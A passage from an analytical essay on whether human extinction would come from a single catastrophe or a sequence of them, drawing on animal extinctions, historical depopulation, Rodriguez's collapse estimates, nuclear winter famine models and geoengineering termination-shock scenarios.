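Here N is the population, A is the threshold, K is the number the environment can support, and r sets the speed of change. Suppose A is 50 and K is 2,000. A population of 2,000 that loses 30 members will replace them. If an earlier disaster has already cut the population to 70, the same loss leaves 40, which is below the threshold, and the population keeps shrinking until it dies out unless something intervenes.

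The heath hen's social mating system might have produced an Allee effect. Males gathered to display, and captive males, which couldn't do so, failed to come into breeding condition, although poor diet may also explain that. Females stayed on their nests during fires, so they probably died in greater numbers than males. The surplus males may then have harassed the remaining females and destroyed nests, as they do in related species. Much of this is conjecture, and when so few birds remain, it's hard to tell an Allee effect from a sex ratio skewed by chance.

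Species can often survive at small numbers, however. The whooping crane fell to about 20 birds by 1944 and now numbers about 840, although *Persistent Genomic Erosion in Whooping Cranes Despite Demographic Recovery* finds that it has lost 70% of its historical genetic diversity. The crested ibis, once common across north-east Asia, was down to seven wild birds in 1981 and is also recovering, according to *Genomic signatures of near-extinction and rebirth of the crested ibis*. Humans protected both species, but the survivors of a global catastrophe would have no such outside help. The Raso lark is a better comparison in that respect. *Genetic diversity, demographic history and neo-sex chromosomes* reports that it has lived on a single islet for about 500 years with a population of a few hundred.

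### Species that needed no separate second blow

The passenger pigeon is a strong counterexample to the idea that a widespread species needs two separate catastrophes to go extinct. Its flocks contained billions of birds and ranged over eastern North America. Commercial hunters used the telegraph to locate the flocks and the railways to ship the meat, and the wild population disappeared within a few decades. The last captive bird died in 1914. Forest clearing also hurt the species, and the remaining flocks may have become too small to breed successfully. But hunters kept killing the birds as their numbers fell, and the species died out without a second, unrelated disaster.

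Hunting on an industrial scale fits Raup's requirement of a stress outside the species' experience. It was so destructive because it persisted. A fire burns out, but hunters can follow the survivors as long as someone will pay for the birds, and the poaching on Martha's Vineyard shows that the price may rise as a species gets rarer. The passenger pigeon is therefore a closer analogy for agency risk than the heath hen.

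Pathogens and poisons can persist too. An introduced fungus killed almost all mature American chestnut trees in the early twentieth century, though roots still send up shoots. Simberloff says the loss of the tree extinguished or endangered several insects that depended on it. In South Asia, the white-rumped vulture went from great abundance to near-extinction in little more than a decade, mainly because the birds fed on cattle that farmers had treated with the painkiller diclofenac. Pacific Standard (2017) uses this decline to argue that common species may need protection as much as rare ones. The chestnut and the vulture both still exist, so they show that one agent can greatly reduce a widespread species, but not that it will kill every member.

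Mosquitoes brought avian pox and malaria to Hawaii's native birds, which were already losing habitat and facing new predators. Air & Space Magazine's *The Disappearing Birds of Hawai’i* (2024) reports that only 21 native songbird species remain, most confined to high mountains where mosquitoes can't live. The cold keeps mosquitoes out, so a warming climate could remove that protection. These were island species with small ranges, though, so their decline is weaker evidence about a species as widespread as humans.

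Recent extinctions generally have a persistent cause. Simberloff found agreement across surveys that humans caused virtually all of them, with habitat change the most common factor and hunting and introduced species also important. Sodhi (2009) adds that some events, such as an asteroid strike or a massive volcanic eruption, can eliminate a whole species at once. Neither kind of extinction requires an earlier catastrophe with a separate cause.

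### Extinctions that happened together

Raup's own data also point to single causes. In the fossil record of the last 600 million years, extinction pulses that killed at least 10% of living species occurred about once every million years, and those that killed at least 65% occurred about once every 100 million years.

Independent accidents could not produce this pattern. If a million species lasted four million years on average and died out independently, about 2,500 would disappear in any 10,000 years, give or take a hundred or so. A sudden 10% pulse would remove 100,000. Raup concluded that extinctions cluster because many species die from a common cause. The pulse at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, killed more than half the species in every region, including plankton, land plants and burrowing molluscs as well as dinosaurs.

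Marshall's *Forty years later* notes that the five famous mass extinctions aren't statistically distinct from background rates. This doesn't undermine Raup's argument about clustering, because he had also found no break between large and small pulses of extinction.

Raup cites David Jablonski's finding that widespread marine molluscs were less likely to die out in most periods, but that a wide range did not protect them during severe mass extinctions. Humans' spread across the world may likewise be good evidence that they can survive common disasters but poor evidence that they can survive the rarest ones.

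Species whose extinctions cluster in the fossil record may not each have died out in a single event. An impact could have shrunk the ranges of thousands of species, and local droughts and diseases could then have killed the survivors over several centuries. The fossils would probably still show only one pulse of extinctions. But ammonites and dinosaurs seem to have been at full diversity until the end of the Cretaceous, so there is no sign that an earlier catastrophe had to weaken them first.

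### Ancient human bottlenecks

Geneticists can look for times when few human ancestors were alive, because a small population loses genetic variation. They usually estimate an effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate. The real population is generally larger, sometimes much larger.

*Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition* (Hu et al., 2023) uses the genomes of 3,154 living people to infer that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for over 100,000 years. *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans During the Early to Middle Pleistocene Transition* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) disputes this, arguing that population histories without the bottleneck can explain the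 data and that other genetic methods should have detected such a severe decline but don't.

Some researchers attribute another disputed bottleneck to the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. They argue that a volcanic winter reduced humanity to a few thousand people. However, archaeologists have found signs that people in southern Africa and India lived through the eruption without a long interruption. Small groups founded the populations that spread out of Africa, which is another explanation for the low genetic diversity of those populations.

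The evidence doesn't favour staged extinction, whether or not the older bottleneck was real. If it was, it suggests that a small human population can last for a very long time without a later threat wiping it out. If it wasn't, humanity has less experience of near-extinction than some people suppose.

Neanderthals might be a better example, because they did die out, about 40,000 years ago. They lived in small groups, and some of their genomes show inbreeding. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen et al., 2019) simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people. Inbreeding alone rarely wiped out a population, but inbreeding, Allee effects and chance together could do so within 10,000 years. The simulation shows only that small numbers could explain the extinction, and other researchers put more weight on climate or on competition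 with modern humans.

### The Black Death and the Americas

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1346 and 1353. Northern Europe had suffered a severe famine in 1315–17, and earlier hardship seems to have made the plague worse for some people. *Selectivity of Black Death mortality with respect to preexisting health* (DeWitte and Wood, 2008) compared skeletons from a London plague cemetery with others from ordinary medieval cemeteries in Denmark. People whose bones showed signs of earlier poor health were more likely to die in the plague than healthier people.

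This gives limited support to the contributory version of the claim, since earlier damage probably raised the death toll. But the plague also devastated places that the famine hadn't touched, and it came nowhere near killing everyone even in places that had suffered the famine. England took until about the seventeenth century to regain its earlier population, partly because plague kept returning. Yet governments, churches and trade continued, and wages rose because workers were scarce.

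The depopulation of the Americas was worse. Estimates of the population in 1492 vary greatly. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch et al., 2019) puts it at about 60 million and calculates that around 90% had died by 1600. Smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases reached people with no previous exposure to them, and conquest made it harder to recover from each epidemic.

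The order of events differed from place to place. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, violence and forced labour had destroyed much of the population before the first well-documented smallpox epidemic in 1518. In Mexico, smallpox struck the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, killed its new ruler and weakened its defence before Spanish forces and their indigenous allies took it the next year. More epidemics followed in 1545 and 1576, while war, displacement and forced labour disrupted farming and reduced births.

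Disease and conquest plainly made each other deadlier, so this case is stronger evidence than the Black Death for the contributory version. But European arrival brought both, so they weren't independent, and simply multiplying the probabilities of disasters that share a cause is misleading.

Some indigenous peoples disappeared entirely, but others survived across North and South America after more than a century of epidemics and conquest. This may be partly because the conquerors often wanted workers, converts or land more than they wanted to kill everyone. This history therefore doesn't show what would happen if a powerful adversary tried to kill all the survivors.

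### What survivors can't observe

The human record can't include an earlier catastrophe that killed all humans, however much archaeology is done, because nobody would be here to study it. Similarly, living people can carry genetic traces only of population bottlenecks that their ancestors survived.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this problem the "anthropic shadow". Suppose, for example, that the chance of human extinction in every 100,000 years is either 1% or 50%. Over 300,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, the species would have about a 97% chance of surviving in the safer case and a 12.5% chance in the more dangerous one. For an outside observer who had chosen to watch humanity from the beginning, its survival would favor the safer case by a factor of nearly eight. But humans who look back at their own history will find that they survived in either case, so on this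 view their survival is much weaker evidence for them.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, contending that survivors can still learn from their past. One argument for this is that observers are less likely to exist at all in a more dangerous world, so their existence is evidence that their world is less dangerous. The dispute affects how much reassurance to take from estimates based on the long survival of *Homo*, including the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

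Evidence from extinct animals avoids survivorship bias, since humans can study a species whether or not it survived. But these animals are an imperfect guide to human extinction. Species such as the heath hen did not depend on food or medicine from another continent, and no past species faced a machine adversary. Even medieval Europeans mostly ate food grown nearby, so when half a village died, each survivor had more land. A modern city that lost half its suppliers might run out of food within weeks.

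## How many people would survive a single catastrophe

The heath hen and the Black Death are weak evidence of how a disaster would affect eight billion people who depend on industry. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate directly how many people would survive a given disaster and whether the survivors could feed themselves.

### Rodriguez's three cases

In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, funded by the Forethought Foundation, analysed three disasters severe enough that civilisation might collapse. She defined collapse as the loss of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government for more than six months. She assumed an initial death toll for each disaster and asked how likely humanity was to die out within about a generation as a fairly direct result.

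She answers in phrases such as "very unlikely", each of which stands for a range of probabilities. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) gives the ranges.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share killed at first | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Infrastructure | No major damage | Major damage | Extensive damage |
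| Climate | No change | Severe cooling | Severe but temporary cooling |
| Example | Pandemic | Nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Chance of fairly direct extinction | Under 0.01% | 1–10% | 10–30% |

She calls extinction "fairly likely" in one sentence about Case 3, but this looks like a slip, because she calls it "fairly unlikely" in both her summary and her final judgement. She guesses that the chance of extinction passes 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the disaster spares infrastructure and the climate.

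Grilo drew straight lines between her estimates to cover other death tolls. For disasters that kill between 10% and 95% of people, the average chance of extinction is about 0.04% if neither infrastructure nor the climate suffers major damage, and about 2% if both do. For disasters that kill more than 95%, the corresponding averages are 25% and 55%. These averages are rough because they give equal weight to every death toll within a range, but the estimates imply that most of the increase in extinction risk comes at death tolls above 95%.

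**Leftover supplies.** Rodriguez expects survivors to live for a while on the food, fuel, medicine and tools that the dead leave behind. She calls this period the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. Her estimates of its length vary. In the 2020 analysis, she estimated that supplies would last billions of survivors several months to a year. In Wiblin and Harris's interview with her, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), she said that shop food and grain would last less than a week if half the population died and the rest shared everything equally. She then said that grain alone would last a week or two.

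The difference matters less when fewer people survive. A grain stock that would feed four billion people for two weeks would feed 80 million for about two years. In Case 3, even the scarcest supplies would feed 800,000 people for fifty years if nothing spoiled, so the limit would be spoilage.

Survivors would need time to learn to live without industry. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers and expects at least a tenth of them to be able to carry on. Other people might struggle, as the Franklin expedition did in the Arctic, where more than a hundred of its members died despite ample supplies because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that such expeditions had lacked and found almost all of it. But reading about a skill is much easier than using it, and her biggest uncertainty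 about Case 1 is whether she underestimates how hard survival would be for beginners.

She expects that if civilisation did collapse in Case 1, fighting over food would reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. One reader objected that this was far too pessimistic, since half the population would need only half the food and could work the best half of the farmland. Another replied that frightened workers might stay at home during such a pandemic, which would stop industry and perhaps leave people hunting and gathering. Even then, by an estimate she cites, the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers.

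**Scattered groups.** If each of n groups of survivors independently has a probability q of dying out, the chance that they all die out is q^n. Suppose q is 99%. If the survivors in Case 3 were split into 800 groups of 1,000 people, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 it would be 45%, and with eight groups of 100,000 it would be 92%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for the larger groups. She would put q at no more than 90% for a group of 10,000, which makes the chance of extinction at most about 1 in 5,000, and at no more than 80% for a group of 100,000, which makes it at most about 17%.

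The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some shared condition, such as cold that ruins farming everywhere, would doom every group. The chance of extinction is then at least 5%, however many groups there are. This is Hanson's point about how survival varies between people, applied to groups. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect all survivors, and that they might all be shocked and distrustful in similar ways. Her own estimate of 10–30% for Case 3 is well above most results of the calculation, so she evidently allows for some of these doubts.

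She has a good reply to the suggestion that conditions might be equally bad everywhere. If a disaster leaves some people alive, that is probably because its effects were uneven. Survivors are therefore likely to be in the places that suffered least, which are also the best places to start again.

### How few people are enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest that has a good chance of lasting. Rodriguez uses the term for a population with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, which she estimates at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A population of 1,000 would be one in eight million of the people alive today. Hanson assumes 100, the bottom of her range, but also mentions an estimate of 10,000, which is well above it.

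A smaller population might survive too. Rodriguez notes that the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The group has higher rates of several genetic diseases, but it grew rapidly. This is good evidence that a population can survive having so few ancestors, but weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because those ancestors lived among much larger populations that grew food and made tools.

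Survivors would also need more than genetic diversity, since a thousand people with enough of it could still starve in one drought. Rodriguez therefore becomes pessimistic once the number of survivors falls to the tens of thousands, a threshold far above her genetic minimum.

In Case 3, the survivors might also be in groups too small to last. Rodriguez estimated that if 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, a band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another one. For groups of a hundred, the area would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. But roads, rivers and abandoned cities would draw people together, and survivors could light signal fires or repair radios.

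But she assumed that survivors were evenly spread, had no oceans or mountains in their way, and wanted to meet. After a war with biological weapons, survivors might avoid strangers. She thinks thousands of groups would be extremely unlikely to keep doing so for a generation, because larger groups could divide up work and produce more.

### What her estimates leave out

Rodriguez excludes extinctions that need a second catastrophe or follow centuries of stagnation. Her low figures therefore don't cover staged extinction and belong in the no-catastrophe term of the two-part equation.

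Suppose, as an invented figure, that a war like the one in Case 2 has a 1% chance of happening this century. Her range for Case 2 would then put the chance of direct extinction between 0.01% and 0.1%. If the survivors also faced the 4.9% chance of a fatal later threat used in the earlier two-event example, the chance of staged extinction would be a little under 0.05%. That falls in the middle of the range for direct extinction, so we can't tell from her estimates whether most extinctions would come in stages. Low figures for direct extinction also don't make staged extinction likely, because humans may be hard to kill by either route.

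The scope of her analysis isn't entirely clear. She excludes a second catastrophe, but in Case 2 she considers whether survivors might use weapons of mass destruction on each other. In her example, all the survivors live in Australia, and one group attacks another with nuclear weapons without realising that fallout or further cooling could make the continent uninhabitable. She considers this very unlikely. If the attack were a separate conflict, this would be a staged extinction, because the same attack would not kill everyone in an intact world.

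Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after hurricanes, tsunamis and other disasters. But as Rodriguez points out, victims of those disasters can usually expect outside help. After a global collapse, she expects armed groups to seize food, and violence to subside once the remaining people have enough to live on. Readers of her analysis questioned whether violence would subside then, because people also fight for revenge or power. Two groups that both want peace may still fight if each fears that the other will attack first. Fighting would not necessarily kill everyone, but it could stop people from planting crops before their stored food runs out.

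Groups that survived the catastrophe could still die out in later disasters. Rodriguez notes that natural disasters killed just under 0.2% of the world's population in 1931, their deadliest year in the last century. Survivors without trade or foreign aid would be more vulnerable, and small differences in yearly risk would greatly change how many groups lasted. If each of 800 isolated groups had a 1% chance of dying out every year, nearly 300 would remain after a century, but with a 5% chance, only about five would. This calculation ignores that successful groups could grow and resettle empty land, but it also ignores shocks that strike many groups at once.

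She acknowledged that the work was preliminary and reported spending about an hour on whether scattered groups would find each other and another hour on natural shocks. Her conclusion about Case 1 would hold despite large errors, but the 10–30% for Case 3 could easily be several times too high or too low.

One reader argued that most of the extinction risk from war comes from a possible future with far deadlier arsenals. The reader imagined a single war fought with millions of nuclear weapons, many engineered diseases, and billions of drones that hunt survivors, even in bunkers. Such drones would be an agency risk, which the calculation for scattered groups doesn't cover.

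### Famine after nuclear war

Case 2 starts with the deaths of 90% of humanity. Nuclear winter models can help check whether a war could kill that many people. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out, and affect the climate for about a decade.

Some of the most detailed famine estimates combine simulations of the climate, crops and fisheries for six possible wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth is between Russia and the United States and its allies. The three wars with 250 weapons differ in the weapons' explosive power. The last column shows the number of people who would have no food by the end of the second year, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

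| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from major crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years. With 47 million tonnes they fall by up to 50%, and with 150 million tonnes by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fall less, but wild fish from the sea supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

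The death tolls also depend on what people do with the remaining food. The estimates in the table assume that international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country shares its food to keep as many people alive as possible. If countries instead shared food equally across the world, and people ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

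In the worst case, about a billion people would remain after the direct deaths and the famine, assuming no death is counted twice. That is fairly close to the 800 million survivors in Case 2. Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries, partly because Australia's wheat yields would fall only slightly or even rise. However, refugees might arrive in large numbers as a result.

These simulations cover food production but leave out radioactive contamination and wrecked infrastructure in the countries that fought. Sharing food efficiently would require governments that still worked and people who obeyed them, so the real toll could be higher. It could also be lower if people found unusual sources of food, such as those Denkenberger and Pearce proposed.

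Some adaptations would depend on long-distance cooperation. ALLFED, which Denkenberger directs, plans how to feed people after disasters. It has found crops that could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but farmers generally plant them far from the tropics, so somebody would have to transport the seed. Rodriguez cites Denkenberger among the experts who expect humanity to stay above the minimum viable population, but he apparently replied to her analysis that he still considers the probability of extinction non-negligible.

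In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the soot estimates for a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They simulated in detail the fire from one weapon in an area modelled on suburban Atlanta, and found that little of its soot would reach the stratosphere. Critics, including some of the scientists who made the famine estimates, replied that crowded South Asian cities contain more to burn and that the simulated winds were too strong for a firestorm to form.

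Recent wildfires offer partial evidence for the nuclear winter models. Fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, as the models predict. But that smoke contained at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than in the smallest war in the table. The fires support the claim that soot would rise and spread once it reached the stratosphere, but they don't show how much soot a burning city would send there.

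The dispute could change the expected death toll by billions. It matters less to the strict version of the claim, because even the largest amount of soot in these models leaves about a billion people with food.

Fallout wouldn't easily kill everyone else. Rodriguez cites an estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout across about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. She puts today's American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which suggests 7.5% if the area is proportional to explosive power. Damaged nuclear reactors could contaminate more land. The death toll could be enormous because many people live in densely populated areas, but large regions would escape lethal doses.

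### Farming without electricity or industry

Harvests could also fall without any change in the climate. A solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or a cyberattack could cut off electricity across much of the world, and without it factories couldn't produce fertiliser, pesticides or fuel. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to estimate how yields of maize, rice, soya beans and wheat would change if this happened everywhere.

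In the first year, when farmers could ration existing stocks of industrial inputs, yields would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would fall by 35–48%. Some places in Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, but most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

Halving the harvest would fall far short of causing human extinction. People could eat grain that now goes to animals, and farmers in the least industrialised regions could continue much as before. But the yield estimates don't account for how food would be distributed. Without working lorries, ports and refrigeration, people in a large city could starve while crops rotted a few hundred kilometres away. The estimates also leave out any fighting that might follow and the possibility of a second bad harvest caused by drought or pests.

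A nuclear war could damage both the climate and industry. If cooling cut crop production by 90% and the loss of industrial inputs halved what remained, a twentieth would be left. Multiplying the losses this way may exaggerate them, since crops stunted by cold would benefit less from fertiliser. A twentieth of the food that now supports eight billion people could in principle support about 400 million. Violence, disease and transport problems would probably reduce that number greatly, but it would have to fall by a factor of several thousand to reach the level at which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not.

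### Would the survivors rebuild?

Survivors who could feed themselves might still never regain what they had lost. In his 2015 GiveWell article, Nick Beckstead argued against the view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction. He was explaining why the grantmaker Open Philanthropy worked on catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions of people as well as on those that might kill everyone.

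Beckstead compares the long-term harm from direct extinction with the harm from lesser catastrophes, which depends on how likely they are and on the chance that civilisation never fully recovers from one. If a lesser catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as direct extinction, even a 1% chance of never recovering would make the two dangers about equal. Beckstead didn't use these numbers, but he guessed that the two harms were roughly comparable for most risks. He thought AI might be an exception, because it might be about as likely to cause extinction directly as to cause a lesser catastrophe. He also thought recovery was significantly more likely than not.

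The harm he had in mind includes permanent stagnation and lasting tyranny, in which people survive. His argument therefore supports the contributory version of the claim only where failure to recover makes extinction more likely.

**Why progress might not resume.** Beckstead notes that the scientific, technological and social progress of the last few centuries has no historical parallel and that nobody fully understands its causes. The historian David Christian told him that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable for a species that could pass on so much knowledge. The economic historian Joel Mokyr disagreed, attributing the Industrial Revolution to an unusual European scientific culture. He thought other countries would never have developed computers or antibiotics without it. If Mokyr is right, survivors could farm for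 thousands of years without industrialising again.

We can't determine from past disasters how many people would survive a single catastrophe. The Black Death killed a larger share of humanity than either world war, but it came before the period of rapid progress that a future disaster might interrupt. During that period, the world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic each killed no more than about 5% of the world's population.

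Science also depends on skills that people learn from each other and can't easily get from books. A catastrophe that hit the main research centres could kill many of the people with those skills and destroy the institutions that train their successors. If scientific progress then stalled for a long time, even rare natural threats would have more time to strike. Survivors might also still have dangerous technology, since using a weapon takes less knowledge than inventing one. Beckstead thought this danger would be greater if the first catastrophe came after people had developed more powerful biological weapons.

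Other obstacles could make a later catastrophe more likely. Survivors might use up accessible fossil fuels before finding a replacement. A breakdown of peace could restart programmes like the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons project, which employed tens of thousands of researchers during the Cold War. A violent or authoritarian society might be less careful in developing AI or trying to engineer the climate. In that case, the earlier catastrophe would increase the chance of a threat that could kill even an intact population, so the extinction would not be staged in the strict sense.

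Rodriguez is more optimistic about recovery. In her 2021 interview, her best guess was that returning to today's technology would take a couple of thousand years at most, a tenth of Hanson's upper estimate for one hundred survivors. Survivors would already know that agriculture and electricity were possible, and could take apart old machines to see how they worked. She also thinks the most useful knowledge is usually the most widely shared. For example, far more people know that germs cause disease than can perform brain surgery.

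The upper limit on natural extinction risk given earlier comes to about 0.23% over two thousand years, with the same caveat about small populations. This figure excludes technological threats, which could become serious again well before recovery was complete.

Her estimates of population growth also need some caution. At 2.2% a year, the fastest rate humanity has reached, a population that had lost 90% of its members would recover in a little over a century. She gives about 240 years for a slower rate typical of farming societies. That implies growth of nearly 1% a year, but the world's population grew by less than 0.1% a year on average over most of the agricultural era. At 0.05% a year, recovery would take about 4,600 years. A surviving population with plenty of empty farmland and some knowledge of medicine would probably grow faster than that, but repeated wars or epidemics could slow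 its growth.

In the same interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez also described how quickly Hiroshima and Nagasaki restored services. Trains were running on the second day after the bombing, and surviving homes had electricity again within about a month. But both cities could get people and materials from the rest of Japan. Small, isolated populations may even lose skills. Rodriguez mentioned reports that some Polynesian islanders forgot how to build boats and that a group in Tasmania lost the ability to make fire.

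Beckstead considered several arguments that a catastrophe might make the future safer. One is that survivors might treat it as a warning and prepare for worse. He replied that warnings tend to be specific. People cite the 1918 pandemic when they argue for protection against disease, for example, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Another argument is that modern civilisation does more harm than good, so disrupting it might be an improvement. Beckstead thought civilisation was beneficial overall and its faults much easier to correct by other means.

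A collapse might also delay dangerous technology while people became wiser. Beckstead doubted that the extra time would help much, because it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives. He thought the quality of the people and institutions in charge when it arrives would matter more. This is a judgement about societies nobody has seen. He believed the harms of a collapse would outweigh the benefits, but acknowledged that he couldn't formally justify that view.

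Humanity might rebuild after a collapse and then collapse again. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* represents this as civilisation moving between levels of technology. In the preindustrial state, civilisation has fallen back to technology from before the Industrial Revolution. In the industrial state, people have rebuilt factories but can't yet do enough damage to cause another collapse. The extinction state is very broad, since it includes any future in which valued life fails to escape the Earth before the Sun dies.

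A simple calculation shows how such cycles affect the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation with dangerous technology has a 1% chance of going extinct in a single blow, a 20% chance of collapsing and a 79% chance of becoming permanently safe. After a collapse, there is a 2% chance that the survivors die out before they rebuild. If they do rebuild, they face the same odds again. The eventual probability of extinction, P, satisfies

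P = 0.01 + 0.2 × (0.02 + 0.98P)

which gives about 1.74%. The first term, 1%, is extinction without any earlier collapse. Another 0.4 percentage points come from survivors who die out before rebuilding for the first time. The remaining 0.34 points come from civilisations that rebuild at least once and go extinct later.

In some of those last cases, a single catastrophe wipes out a fully recovered civilisation, and would have wiped out the original one too. The earlier collapse raised the risk of extinction by making humanity go through the same dangerous period twice. But it didn't leave people weaker when the final catastrophe struck, so these cases don't count as staged extinction under the counterfactual tests.

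## Written scenarios of a first catastrophe and a later one

Rodriguez left second catastrophes out of her estimates, and the two-event model treats the later threat as little more than a yearly rate. Anyone writing a scenario has to choose a specific first catastrophe and a specific later threat, and explain why people who survived the first would not survive the second. That explanation is the useful part, because a story can easily contain two disasters without showing that the second could cause extinction only because the first had happened.

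### A decline lasting a thousand years

Tonn and MacGregor built their scenario from three blocks of events. In the first, a large part of humanity dies within relatively few years. In the second, civilisation and its technology regress, and the population falls further. In the third, the environment changes worldwide in ways the remaining people are unprepared to handle, and the last human suffocates by the year 3000.

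The loss of technology between the two catastrophes matters most. An industrial society can make oxygen, as submarine crews do, and could perhaps keep some people alive in sealed buildings, but a farming village can't do either. The early deaths matter mainly because they lead to this loss. If civilisation had declined more slowly for some other reason, the same change in the air would have been just as deadly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call this a capability risk.

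The ending only partly passes the counterfactual tests. Unbreathable air would kill nearly everyone even in a world without the earlier disasters, so the extinction counts as staged only if some people in that world would have survived. That seems plausible if the air recovered within a few decades. If it stayed unbreathable for thousands of years, even well-equipped shelters might fail, and the earlier disasters would have changed little except the date of extinction.

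The survivors must also stay technologically weak for most of a millennium, which is conceivable, since Hanson allows up to twenty thousand years for recovery. An unrelated natural disaster during that time is harder to believe, because the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year comes to about 0.1% over a thousand years. The scenario becomes more probable if the environmental events are delayed effects of something people did before the collapse, such as altering the climate.

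### A collapse that lets the planet heat up

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a delayed threat of this kind that begins with stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposed way to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing them. They fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise by around 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper appeared, and would eventually reach the level expected without any spraying. Climate researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

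Nobody would want this to happen, so Baum and colleagues expect a broad international programme to continue unless a collapse makes that impossible. Neither World War II nor the combination of World War I and the 1918 influenza would have stopped such a programme, because major industrial countries such as the United States could still have carried it on. A worse pandemic or a nuclear war might stop it.

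In Baum and colleagues' main example, a pandemic kills a large part of humanity and ends trade between regions. The survivors live in isolated farming areas, where harvests shrink as fertiliser and fuel run out. They could presumably get by with manual labour if nothing else went wrong, but the climate then changes so fast that farmers don't know what to plant from one year to the next. The scientists who could have advised them are probably gone, and the right seed may not be available. A few very hot days at the wrong moment can ruin a harvest. In the worst case, no existing crop would suit a whole growing season.

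The first catastrophe is necessary here because it both stops the spraying and takes away the means to cope with the heat. The scenario does well on both counterfactual tests, since an intact world could resume spraying or adapt, and the survivors of the pandemic would have a good chance of recovering if the climate stayed as it was.

It seems reasonable to count the collapse and the warming as two catastrophes, though they are clearly not independent. The heat comes from gases that people emitted long before the collapse, and the collapse only removes what was holding it back. One could object that the warming is a delayed effect of the collapse, as nuclear winter is of nuclear war, but the smoke in a nuclear winter comes from the war itself.

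This scenario is more worrying because the second catastrophe depends on the first. In the earlier two-event example, an unrelated threat had only a 4.9% chance of arriving during a hundred-year recovery. Here, if the spraying was masking a lot of warming and nobody resumes it, the second catastrophe is almost certain to follow within years.

Whether the warming would kill everyone is much less clear. Baum and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and conclude only that they can't rule extinction out. A small population would have plenty of empty land and could move to cooler places. Even the largest simulated nuclear winter left enough food for about a billion people. To cause extinction, the heat would have to ruin farming more completely than that, in every region where people remained.

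If the first catastrophe were a nuclear war, smoke would quickly cool the planet. Temperatures would then climb as both the smoke and the sprayed particles cleared. The two effects might partly cancel out, but cooling followed by warming could also make farming harder than either would alone.

### Could someone resume the spraying?

Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that termination shock is much less likely than other researchers had assumed. For it to happen, the spraying would have to be masking substantial warming, stop suddenly, and stay stopped for many months. The amount of particles decays exponentially, with about 92% remaining after a month and half after a little over eight months. The oceans take time to warm too, so people would have at least several months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much.

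Resuming it would also be cheap by government standards. Parker and Irvine use a high estimate of $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year for running costs. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before the equipment cost exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the twenty largest economies. China or the United States could keep the cost below 1% of its own output after losing 70% of its economy. By comparison, World War II reduced Europe's output by 21%. If several countries kept spare aircraft, the programme could also survive a terrorist attack or a regional disaster.

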